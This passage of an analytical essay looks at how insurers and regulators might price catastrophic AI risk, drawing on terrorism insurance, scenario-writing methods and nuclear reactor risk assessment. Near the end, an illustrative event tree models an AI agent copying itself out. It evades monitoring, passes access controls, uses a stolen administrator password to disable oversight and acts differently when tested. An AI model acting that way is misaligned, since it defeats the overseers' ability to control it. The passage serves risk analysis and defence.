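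Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests were valuable, particularly because the future of AI is so uncertain, but did not promise a separate test. The Bank was instead studying a range of AI scenarios so that its existing tests would cover them, and working to include AI in tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption. It was also working with other countries to simulate AI agents trading in financial markets, to see when they might all buy or sell together and worsen a crisis.

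Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She thought financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly. The Treasury said it expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

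By October the Bank was considering AI as the subject of its next system-wide exercise, which would cover many kinds of financial firm at once. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that the Bank had other options and had not decided. Its current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development, whereas most p(doom) estimates are about AI becoming extremely capable.

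The Bank of England has since expressed more concern about the technology itself. Its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 notes that recent incidents have illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It treats these challenges mainly as a source of cyber and operational risk.

Trout and colleagues want a broader set of scenarios. They recommend that the PRA, the Council of Lloyd's and the US Federal Insurance Office commission or encourage models of AI catastrophes, and that Lloyd's track its whole market's exposure to frontier AI. A simple scenario might assume that 300 of an insurer's customers rely on the same AI model and would claim an average of £2 million each if it failed for a week. The insurer could then compare the total loss of £600 million with its capital.

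## Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Terrorism resembles the misuse of AI more than weather does. Insurers have few large losses to learn from, and attackers adapt, since they can choose another building if one is guarded. American insurers covered terrorism for years without charging for it, tried to drop it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and now sell it with federal financial backing.

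### How insurers withdrew

Before the attacks, most business insurance policies in the United States did not exclude terrorism. Insurers thought the risk so low that they neither identified nor priced it separately, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), testimony by Congress's audit agency, GAO. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns the reinsurer General Re, admitted the mistake in a letter to shareholders quoted in Insurance Journal (2001). He wrote that Berkshire and the rest of the industry had covered terrorist acts in policies meant for other risks and "received no additional premium for doing so".

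Buffett wrote that enormous catastrophes happen from time to time. A few months later he said he had broken the "Noah rule", which Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Earnings Hit by Sept. 11th* (2002) quotes as "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does". Berkshire had known such losses were possible but had neither charged for them nor limited how much it could lose.

The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid about two thirds of that, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The total was hard to estimate even after the attacks. In February 2002 GAO cited estimates of about $50 billion, well above the Treasury figure, which is about $33 billion in 2001 dollars. Berkshire called its estimate of its own losses, $2.275 billion, a guess.

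Reinsurers could stop covering terrorism quickly because regulators do not control the terms of their contracts. Most of those contracts ended at the start of January 2002, and few of the new ones covered terrorism. Insurers still carried the whole risk on policies they had already sold. They needed permission from state regulators to exclude it, and 45 states had agreed by 22 February to a standard exclusion for attacks that caused more than $25 million of damage or 50 serious casualties. But the law kept insurers from excluding terrorism entirely. GAO notes that nearly every state required workers' compensation to cover injuries at work from any cause. About 30 states also made fire insurers pay for a fire however it started, and fire did much of the damage at the World Trade Center.

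The loss of cover affected businesses that were never attacked, because lenders often required terrorism insurance. By May 2002 the lack of insurance was stopping some property and construction deals, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Economic Perspectives on Terrorism Insurance* (2002). Trout and colleagues say that the same kind of loan condition grounded commercial aviation. They put the total economic cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for deaths and destroyed property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and think insurers made it worse by withdrawing.

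It is unclear how much the lack of terrorism insurance hurt the wider economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Insurance* records that in early 2002, with no federal scheme in place, major economic problems had not appeared and Congress was losing interest. There is good evidence that particular projects stopped, but nobody has separated the economy-wide effect of missing insurance from the effects of fear and of a recession that had already begun.

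### The federal backstop

Buffett had argued that only the US government could reinsure the largest attacks. He wrote that a nuclear attack on New York might have caused $1 trillion of insured damage, far more than the capital of all the world's insurers. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover but lets them set the price. In return, the government pays part of the claims after a large attack.

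Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums on the relevant kinds of policy last year and an attack costs it $700 million. Its deductible is 20% of those premiums, so it pays the first $200 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million, or $400 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million. The government pays only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism and the industry's total losses exceed $200 million.

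The government charges no premium in advance. It recovers its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of businesses that bought no terrorism cover. The Treasury has to collect 140% of what it spent, or $560 million in this example, unless the industry's own payouts exceed a set amount, which is $58.7 billion in 2026. Trout and colleagues still call the scheme a subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. "Subsidy" is a fair description for the riskiest buildings, since other policyholders help to pay for them.

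The scheme has an annual cap of $100 billion. Above that, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything, so about nine tenths of the loss in Buffett's nuclear example would go unpaid. An AI catastrophe with a loss as large as the one in Buffett's example would also exceed a $100 billion backstop.

According to a U.S. House of Representatives report (2026), Congress intended the scheme to last three years, while insurers rebuilt their capital and improved their models. Congress has since renewed it four times, and it now runs until the end of 2027. In June 2026, bills to extend it to 2034 were pending in both chambers.

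### Estimating how often attackers will strike

Modelling firms adapted the method they used for hurricanes. They listed thousands of possible attacks, each with a target and a weapon, and calculated the damage to nearby buildings and people. Engineers understand explosions and fires well enough to make these calculations workable. The yearly probability of each attack was much harder to estimate, because it depends on what a few people decide to do.

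One solution was to ask specialists, such as former intelligence officers. In a common procedure, each specialist independently estimates the chance of various attacks, sees the others' anonymous answers, and then revises. This removes some careless errors and stops the most senior person from dominating. But it does not provide a record of past attacks to check the answers against, and specialists with similar backgrounds may make the same mistakes.

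Modellers used game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices, to estimate how attacks would be spread among targets. Suppose attackers want to cause as much damage as they can. An attack on a financial district would cause $10 billion of damage and has a 10% chance of success, so its expected damage is $1 billion. An attack on a shopping centre would cause $2 billion of damage and has a 40% chance of success, so its expected damage is $800 million. The attackers choose the financial district. If better security there halves their chance of success, the expected damage falls to $500 million and they switch to the shopping centre. The district's better security has therefore increased the risk to the shopping centre's insurer.

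The same could happen with AI. If one company makes its model refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, some attackers will use another company's model. An insurer that looked only at the first company's safeguards would overestimate how much they had reduced the total risk. But game theory is much better at predicting where attackers will go than how many there will be, so modellers still estimate the number of attempts a year mostly by judgement.

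Insurers seem to have only modest confidence in the results. In comments quoted by the U.S. Treasury, a trade association of mutual insurers calls terrorism "fundamentally an uninsurable risk", partly because insurers cannot predict when attacks will occur. The association was asking Congress to extend the backstop, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. But insurers' pricing also suggests limited confidence. About 31% of insurers charge nothing extra for terrorism cover included in a wider policy, and the rest charge less than 3% of the premium on average. Competition and the backstop probably explain some of this, but insurers would be less likely to include the cover for free if they trusted their estimates of the risk.

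Most insurers together earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, or $2.8 billion a year. Before expenses and inflation, that would pay for one disaster as costly as the September 2001 attacks every 21 years. The government carries part of the risk and many policies include the cover free, so the 21-year figure should not be read as the industry's forecast of how often such a disaster will happen.

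Models can still produce very exact figures. The Treasury simulated a self-spreading ransomware attack on a widely used operating system, using a portfolio based on 61 insurers. The simulated loss averaged $239 million a year. The exceedance curve showed no loss at a return period of 50 years, $3.3 billion at 100 years and $49.2 billion at 1,000 years. WannaCry, a similar real attack in 2017, cost insurers an estimated $60 million. The cyber insurance market has grown since then, but the 1,000-year figure is an extrapolation to a loss about 800 times as large as WannaCry's.

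### The yearly invented attack

The Treasury also collects loss estimates that don't depend on how often attacks happen. Since 2017, its yearly request for data from insurers, known as the data call, has included a hypothetical attack with a specified location, damage and number of casualties. Larger insurers estimate what they would owe under their current policies. The scenario is new each year, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). In 2024 it was a bombing in Atlanta that spread radioactive contamination.

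As in other stress tests, insurers estimate only their losses, using their own records of the buildings and workers they cover. They also have to report how much reinsurers and the government would pay.

In the 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, would have cost the insurers that answered about $1.5 billion. The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack on the cloud services they support. Physical damage and injuries would have cost about $1.6 billion, and cyber losses would have added $12.9 billion. Businesses far from Virginia would have made claims because they depended on the same computers. An insurer could easily miss this accumulation risk if it looked only at a map of its customers.

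The answers show how policies would respond to an attack like the one described, but nobody can check them against a real loss unless such an attack happens. They also exclude liability claims, which the Treasury finds too hard to project.

### "Dark speculation" about AI

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) turns the Treasury's data call into a general method for studying frontier AI. Underwriters estimate each scenario's probability, which the Treasury does not ask for, as well as its cost.

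Their method starts from what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing on record. To counter it, Carpenter and colleagues sort possible disasters into three classes:

- **Observed events** have already happened, so analysts can count them and measure their losses.
- **Imagined events** have not happened, but somebody has described them in enough detail for an underwriter to assess.
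- **Unimagined events** could happen, but nobody has thought of them yet.

An event can move from unimagined to imagined when someone writes a scenario about it, and from either class to observed when it happens. In this model nobody forgets, so events never move back.

An agency, which could be a public body, charity or company, writes one detailed scenario and sends it to a group of underwriters, who estimate its yearly probability and the loss if it happens. The agency adds these figures to its estimate of total risk, updates the figures for disasters that have occurred, publishes the result and starts on another scenario.

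The loss model is one that insurers already use:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of disasters up to time *t*, each *Z* is the loss from one of them, and *X*(*t*) is the total loss. Both the number of disasters and the size of each loss are random. If two AI disasters in ten years cost $3 billion and $5 billion, *N*(10) is 2 and *X*(10) is $8 billion. If such disasters occur independently at an average rate of 0.2 a year, about one decade in seven will have none. If the average loss is $4 billion, the expected annual loss is 0.2 × $4 billion, or $0.8 billion.

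Someone who relies only on history would stop there. Carpenter and colleagues add the imagined events, as in this invented example:

| Event | Class | Average number a year | Average loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a widely used AI system | Observed | 0.2 | $4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Imagined | 0.01 | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
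| AI-assisted pandemic | Imagined | 0.001 | $1,000 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Anything nobody has thought of | Unimagined | Unknown | Unknown | Left out |
| Total | | | | $2.3 billion |

The estimate that uses both classes is $2.3 billion a year, nearly three times the estimate from history. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the fact that an analyst without a formal process may still think of some scenarios. If *π* is the share of the imagined risk that this analyst notices, the shortfall is:

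(1 − π) × expected annual loss from imagined events

If *π* is 40%, the analyst misses 60% of $1.5 billion, or $0.9 billion, and arrives at $1.4 billion. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year, because the missing events are the largest ones. The advantage of writing scenarios is greatest at the start and shrinks if other analysts gradually learn to think of the same dangers.

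### Inflated probabilities

The formula measures how far the history-based estimate falls below the scenario-based estimate, not how far either is from the truth. If the pandemic's real yearly probability is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the true total is $1.31 billion. The $2.3 billion estimate is then 76% too high, while the estimate from the analyst who noticed only 40% of the imagined risk is 7% too high. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses, but they assume that those errors average out to zero, which would not happen if the errors always went in one direction.

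A vivid story could easily cause such an error. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, but can also make the disaster easier to picture and so seem more likely. The attack in the Atlanta scenario takes place at one street corner on one morning. An underwriter asked for its probability has to decide whether the question is about that corner, any attack of that kind in Atlanta, or any in the country. If two scenarios describe slightly different failures of the same power grid, adding their probabilities may count one danger twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the probabilities can be added only if the categories do not overlap.

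Their main protection against exaggeration is to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters. People who have spent weeks making a disaster believable are poor judges of how likely it is. Independent underwriters can find a scenario coherent and still give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also consider what happens if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. One inflated estimate could then push the total past the point where a regulator would ban or delay a technology, when ignoring the scenario would have led to a better decision. This danger is greatest early on, when there are few other scenarios for comparison.

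They then show that the method improves the estimate if underwriters become sceptical enough as the imagined disaster gets larger. But the model assumes this scepticism, and there is reason to doubt it. People find very small probabilities hard to express, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with percentages and odds showed. Underwriters answering a questionnaire also don't face the penalties of selling a real policy, where they lose customers if they guess too high and lose money if they guess too low. Asking them for the probability of the broad type of disaster before they read the story would be a useful extra precaution.

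A scenario can be useful even if the probability assigned to it is badly wrong. Carpenter and colleagues want each scenario to include a point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. For example, an AI company might notice a customer asking for help with a weapon and alert the authorities.

### Events nobody has imagined

The agency's total leaves out events nobody has thought of, however many scenarios it writes. Carpenter and colleagues reply that this gives the history-based analyst no advantage, since that analyst cannot foresee those events either. They suggest using varied teams and checking how the teams choose their scenarios, because people tend to imagine disasters that resemble familiar ones. They argue that even a biased selection is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. Their argument is reasonable as long as the probabilities are about right.

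They admit that the process could also make people overconfident. An agency that has priced two hundred scenarios may feel that it has covered nearly everything, and so leave a smaller margin for surprises than an analyst who has priced none. The total should therefore be treated as a minimum only if its probabilities are not inflated, and nobody can calculate how much to add for surprises.

Terrorists make the problem harder because they could read the published scenarios and learn from them. Similarly, a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions its overseers had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though fewer experts could then improve them. They assume in their basic model that disasters occur independently, but one newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in a row. They say a more complicated version could allow for this.

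Human extinction does not fit into the sum, because the model requires the average loss from each kind of disaster to be finite. If an analyst gave extinction an infinite cost, the total would be infinite whether its probability were 10% or one in a billion, and every other scenario would become irrelevant. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators against that kind of reasoning, and say that any exercise that includes the end of the world should also consider how people would try to prevent it.

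## Insuring nuclear power plants

American engineers and insurers both had to estimate the danger from nuclear power plants with almost no accidents to learn from. Engineers calculated how often a reactor core would melt. Insurers set premiums, and consultants later worked out from those premiums how often the insurers seemed to expect a very large claim. The insurers' figure was about fifty times as high as the engineers', and some people who want insurers to help regulate AI cite it as evidence that insurers can price a new, catastrophic risk.

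The first official estimate of the probability of a severe reactor accident came from a poll of experts, much like today's surveys of p(doom). In 1957, while Congress was preparing a law on nuclear liability, a government laboratory found that a reactor that lost its cooling water, its emergency cooling and its containment could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission used the poll to put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. It conceded that the true figure was unknown and always would be.

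### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study to calculate the risk of reactor accidents instead of relying on opinion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the work in 1975 and published it that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, which took 60 people three years. About 50 large commercial reactors were then running in the United States. Together they had operated for about 200 reactor-years (the total years of operation across all reactors) without a core melting.

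Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the observed failure rates of individual parts to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. The probabilities for the branches come from fault trees, which trace the failure of a whole system back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it.

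Suppose a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if the emergency cooling then fails. The cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one power supply that both need. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the power supply fails one time in 10,000.

Both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Emergency cooling fails: 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

Core melts by this route: 0.001 × 0.0002 = 0.0000002 a year, or 1 in 5 million

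The Reactor Safety Study examined thousands of routes to a core melt and added up the probabilities of the ones that mattered. It estimated one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with a factor of five uncertainty either way, or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant a 1-in-200 chance each year of a melt somewhere in the country, the same annual probability that European insurers now use to set their capital.

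The team then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data to estimate the damage outside the plant.

| Damage outside the plant | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Less than $1 million (the most likely result of a melt) | 1 in 20,000 |
| About $150 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| About $1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| About $14 billion (the largest calculated) | 1 in 1 billion |

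This is an exceedance curve for a kind of loss that had never happened. Using the same method, the team concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that stops both, such as a technician making the same mistake on each. The chance of losing both pumps then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and a melt by this route becomes nearly six times as likely. Engineers call the loss of both pumps from a single cause a common-cause failure. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables belonging to several safety systems at once.

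Critics attacked the study so strongly that the NRC asked an outside panel to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Weak treatment of failures with a common cause would make it too low, but regulators' cautious assumptions would make it too high, as would leaving out operators' ability to improvise, which had helped at Browns Ferry. The panel was certain only that the study's range of uncertainty was too narrow, but could not say by how much. It was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

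The panel found the calculations very hard to follow. It also found that the summary, the part most people read, was a poor guide to them. An NRC history says the summary presented its low probabilities with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty". The NRC accepted the panel's findings, according to *TMI-2 Reports Summary*.

One panel member doubted that such calculations could ever give high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by operating experience. When the study came out, reactors had run for 200 reactor-years without a melt, which could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Confidence that the true rate was near 1 in 20,000 therefore had to come from the study's event and fault trees.

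In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of water, a relief valve stuck open, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. The accident involved an unplanned shutdown, a small leak and human error, all of which the Reactor Safety Study had identified as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to these factors. The study's description of how a melt might happen was more accurate than its estimate of how often one would.

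By early 1981, American reactors of the kind Rasmussen studied had run for 517 reactor-years. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was 2.6%. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it was 12%. One accident cannot prove either rate wrong, but it made higher rates much more credible.

### How the insurance pool worked

Utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made clear who would be liable for an accident, required plants to carry insurance, and provided government money for larger losses (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*). Insurers pooled their capacity in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), so each company would bear only a small part of any claim.

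The act now covers claims in two layers. ANI's liability policy pays first. If claims exceed it, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, whichever plant had the accident. Total liability is capped at the sum of the two layers. Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity* (2011) records an increase in this cap from $560 million to $9.3 billion, and it has risen since. With a $9.3 billion cap, an accident that did $20 billion of damage would leave $10.7 billion of claims that neither the insurers nor the reactor owners had to pay.

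*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap does not limit the harm itself. Reitze and Rowe (1987) criticised nuclear liability cover as "only the illusion of coverage" and proposed that utilities set up their own compensation fund if insurers would not offer enough.

ANI had too few past claims to base premiums on, so it sent specialist engineers to inspect each site. Their findings still help determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. In 1981 a plant's annual liability premium could range from $273,000 to $750,000, depending mainly on the reactor's power and on the people and property nearby.

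Trout cites evidence that the rating factor agrees fairly well with NRC reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's inspection body. The index is usually private, so the agreement suggests that ANI's engineers can tell better-run plants from worse ones. It doesn't show that the average premium is right, because an insurer could rank every plant correctly and still charge all of them ten times too much.

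Inspections can also prevent accidents, even if the inspectors don't know the probability of a meltdown. The utilities' mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) mentions a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two most senior executives.

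### What the premiums implied

The evidence for the insurers' accuracy comes from a 1981 report by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, about a fund to pay for dismantling reactors after serious accidents. They needed the probability of such an accident, and one of their methods was to work backwards from insurance premiums.

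An insurer's premium has to cover its expenses, its small claims and its very large ones. If most of the cost comes from claims that use up the whole policy, the implied probability of such a claim is roughly:

P = premium × (1 − share spent on expenses) × share of losses from full-limit claims ÷ policy limit

ANI's property insurance, which covered the plant itself, had a limit of $300 million and cost between $1 million and $1.75 million a year. After 30% goes to expenses, a premium of $1.4 million leaves $980,000 for losses. Chernick and colleagues assumed that full-limit claims accounted for 75% of losses, or $735,000. Dividing that by $300 million gives an implied probability of a full-limit claim of 0.245% a year, or about 1 in 400.

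They then adjusted for the interest that insurers earn on premiums before paying claims, for expected increases in policy limits, and for refunds. This gave estimates of between 1 in 622 and 1 in 307 for property insurance and between 1 in 571 and 1 in 219 for liability insurance. They summarised the two as about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200. Premiums at the utilities' own mutuals were much less informative, being consistent with anything from 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 64, because a mutual can charge low premiums and demand more money from its members after an accident.

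ANI clearly did not base its premiums on the Reactor Safety Study. The average liability premium was $380,000 a year, but Chernick and colleagues calculated that the study's melt rate of 1 in 20,000 would justify only about $12,700, even if every melt used up the whole policy.

### Whether the insurers were more accurate

Trout (2025) treats the 1-in-400 figure as an estimate of how often reactor cores would be damaged and says later accident data proved it more accurate than the engineers' estimate, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

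The premiums date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, dividing one accident by 517 reactor-years, or by 416 without the small early reactors, gave a figure close to the insurers'. The 75% share for full-limit claims also depends on an assumed $300 million payment for Three Mile Island, so the insurers' estimate already includes the accident and can't be credited with predicting it.

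The one estimate from before the accident is from 1973, when Denenberg derived a probability of 1 in 1,700 from the rate for the last million dollars of liability cover. This was nearly twelve times the figure that the engineers published two years later, so insurers may already have been more cautious than the engineers. But Denenberg's estimate was for a claim large enough to reach the top of the policy. Three Mile Island had cost ANI's liability insurance about $78 million by 1981, including money set aside for future payments, against a limit of $160 million. Chernick and colleagues also doubted that the price of the last million meant much, since plant owners had to buy all the cover anyway.

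A large claim also doesn't require a core melt, since a plant can suffer enormous damage without one. The Reactor Safety Study predicted that most melts would do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant, but Three Mile Island led to a $25 million liability settlement even though little radiation escaped. The engineers may have been wrong about the cost of a melt as well as its probability.

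A premium also includes a risk load. Chernick and colleagues assumed that ANI charged none beyond its stated expenses, because even the largest possible loss, after foreign reinsurance, was only about 4% of a year's profits for the insurers they examined. They admitted that they could not measure the load. If ANI collected twice its expected losses, the implied probability would fall to 1 in 800, and if it collected five times, to 1 in 2,000. Trout notes in a 2024 paper that insurers tend to charge more when they are uncertain, which would also lower the implied probability.

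The accident data that Trout cites come from *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), an NRC memorandum that does not discuss insurers. NRC staff had examined real incidents and estimated the chance that each would have gone on to damage the core. Suppose 70 reactors together have ten minor incidents in a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage, and one serious incident with a 1-in-10 chance. The chances add up to 0.11, and dividing by 70 gives about 1 in 636 per reactor-year. Taylor reported that the total had fallen substantially since the 1970s, but warned that its absolute level was very uncertain.

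An earlier result from the same programme, which the NRC began on the Lewis panel's recommendation, supports the insurers better. From incidents between 1969 and 1979, NRC (1982) estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Like the premiums, this estimate reflects the Three Mile Island accident.

| Source | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Expert poll, 1957 | Melt with failed containment | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
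| Liability premiums, 1973 | Claim reaching the top of the policy | 1 in 1,700 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Premiums, 1981 | Very large insurance claim | About 1 in 400 |
| Accident record to early 1981 | Accident that closes a reactor for good | 1 in 517 |
| Analysis of incidents, 1982 | Severe core damage | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |

The record since then seems to fit the engineers' estimates better. The United States has had roughly 100 power reactors for most of the past 45 years, or about 4,500 reactor-years, without a core melt. A rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years would have produced about 11. Worldwide, five power reactors have had severe core melts in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, the top of the Reactor Safety Study's range. Including smaller accidents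 at early reactors would raise the rate.

This does not show that the engineers were right either, because the plants changed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better training, clearer control rooms and more reliable equipment. Taylor says the reliability of one important backup cooling system improved by a factor of 5 to 100. The 1981 premiums probably fit the risk of the 1970s plants, and the insurers had probably learned of that risk largely from Three Mile Island, like everyone else.

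Manufacturers now quote far lower accident rates. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites claims of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for one newer design and one in 2 million for another. No reactor fleet will run long enough to check such numbers directly. The NRC uses probabilistic risk assessment throughout its work but combines the results with engineers' qualitative judgement.

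### What a capped policy leaves out

In 1981 ANI's liability limit was $160 million, about 2% of the $7 billion of damage in the 1957 study and about 1% of the largest loss in the Reactor Safety Study. ANI would lose the same amount whether an accident cost $200 million or $14 billion, so even a perfectly accurate premium would have been of little use for judging the risk of the worst accidents.

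Two underwriters might agree that a claim will reach the policy limit once in 400 reactor-years but disagree about how many of those accidents would cost more than $10 billion. If one thought a tenth would and the other thought one in 10,000 would, their estimates would differ by a factor of 1,000, but they would charge the same premium because the policy pays nothing above its limit. For the same reason, the price of a capped AI policy could not reflect its insurer's view of extinction risk.

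Trout (2025) acknowledges that policy limits protect the nuclear insurers from truly catastrophic losses. ANI has passed a smaller share of its risk to reinsurers over time, which suggests growing confidence, but after inflation its maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957. Nuclear insurance is good evidence that a pool can profitably insure a catastrophic risk up to a limit for decades, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk above that limit.

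### Applying the method to AI

Researchers have started to borrow methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries for AI. Kierans and colleagues favour safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They also cite research showing that hazard-analysis tools from aviation and medicine find problems in machine-learning systems, but that they work well only if people keep monitoring the systems after release. In a 2024 paper, Trout expects insurers to model the causes of AI disasters, as they do for nuclear plants, because there will be too few past losses to rely on.

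A simple event tree with invented numbers shows what such a model would need. Each range runs from one-fifth of the central estimate to five times it, and is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Step | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent tries to copy itself to outside computers | Once a year | 0.2 to 5 times a year |
| Monitoring misses the attempt | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |
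| Access controls fail to block it | 10% | 2% to 50% |
| The developer cannot find and shut down the copy | 10% | 2% to 50% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 1 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or one uncontrolled copy in 10,000 years. To get a range, an analyst has a computer draw a value for each step and multiply the draws, thousands of times. If the errors in the steps are unrelated, high values partly cancel low ones, and about 90% of the results will lie within a factor of 25 of the best estimate, between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 400 a year. If the analyst has been too optimistic or too pessimistic about every step, the errors don't cancel, and the answer could be as low as 1 in 6 million a year or as high as 1 in 16 when every step is at the same end of its range.

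Carlsmith's six premises amount to one path through a tree like this. A full assessment would add other paths, such as theft of the model by a foreign government, and would follow each path through to a loss measured in money or lives.

The main objection is that AI systems do not have independent parts with known failure rates. A manufacturer can test thousands of identical pumps, and next year's pumps will behave in much the same way, but successive AI models may behave differently. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI systems adapt and behave differently in different settings, so both the probability and the severity of harm are uncertain in Knight's sense.

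Common causes are also a bigger problem for AI. A capable AI agent might try to act when several safeguards are weak, whereas a pump can't time its failure for when its backup is under repair. Suppose that in one attempt out of ten, the agent obtains an administrator's password that lets it switch off the monitoring and pass the access controls. The chance that an attempt beats both safeguards rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10, and the yearly probability of an uncontrolled copy rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If the monitor is another copy of the same model, it may also share the agent's flaws.

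Better data could narrow some of the ranges. AI developers could record attempts to get around safeguards and estimate how close each came to succeeding, as the NRC did with reactor incidents. They could also test how often monitoring misses a planted attempt, though a model that recognises the test may behave differently in real use.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that where data are inadequate, analysts can still use the trees to map how accidents might unfold, and should state the limits of their knowledge and not be pressed to quantify what they can't. An AI developer benefits from learning that one password defeats two safeguards, whether the yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. An insurer could require the developer to fix the problem before selling it a policy, but would still have to set a price.

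## How underwriters price when experts disagree or the model may be wrong

Underwriters often have to set a price when experts give only a range of probabilities or contradict one another. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied this by asking professionals to price the same risk with clear or ambiguous probabilities. The professionals usually charged more when the probabilities were ambiguous.

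### Pricing a computer warranty and a leaking tank

For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), Hogarth and Kunreuther surveyed North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society by post. One question, which 469 actuaries answered, was about a warranty on a computer component that cost $100 to repair. They had to recommend the lowest price per computer that would cover the repairs, excluding expenses.

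The probability of failure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%, depending on the version. Experts agreed on that figure in the clear versions and disagreed in the ambiguous ones, where the questionnaire called it the actuary's "best estimate" but warned against having any confidence in it. The versions also differed in whether computers failed independently or shared a manufacturing fault that would break all of them or none.

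| Price as a multiple of the expected loss | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Clear probability | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Ambiguous probability | 1.8 | 2.8 |

These multiples come from the average ratio of expected loss to price. Six actuaries refused to quote any price. All six had ambiguous versions of the scenario, and five had versions in which the computers all failed together.

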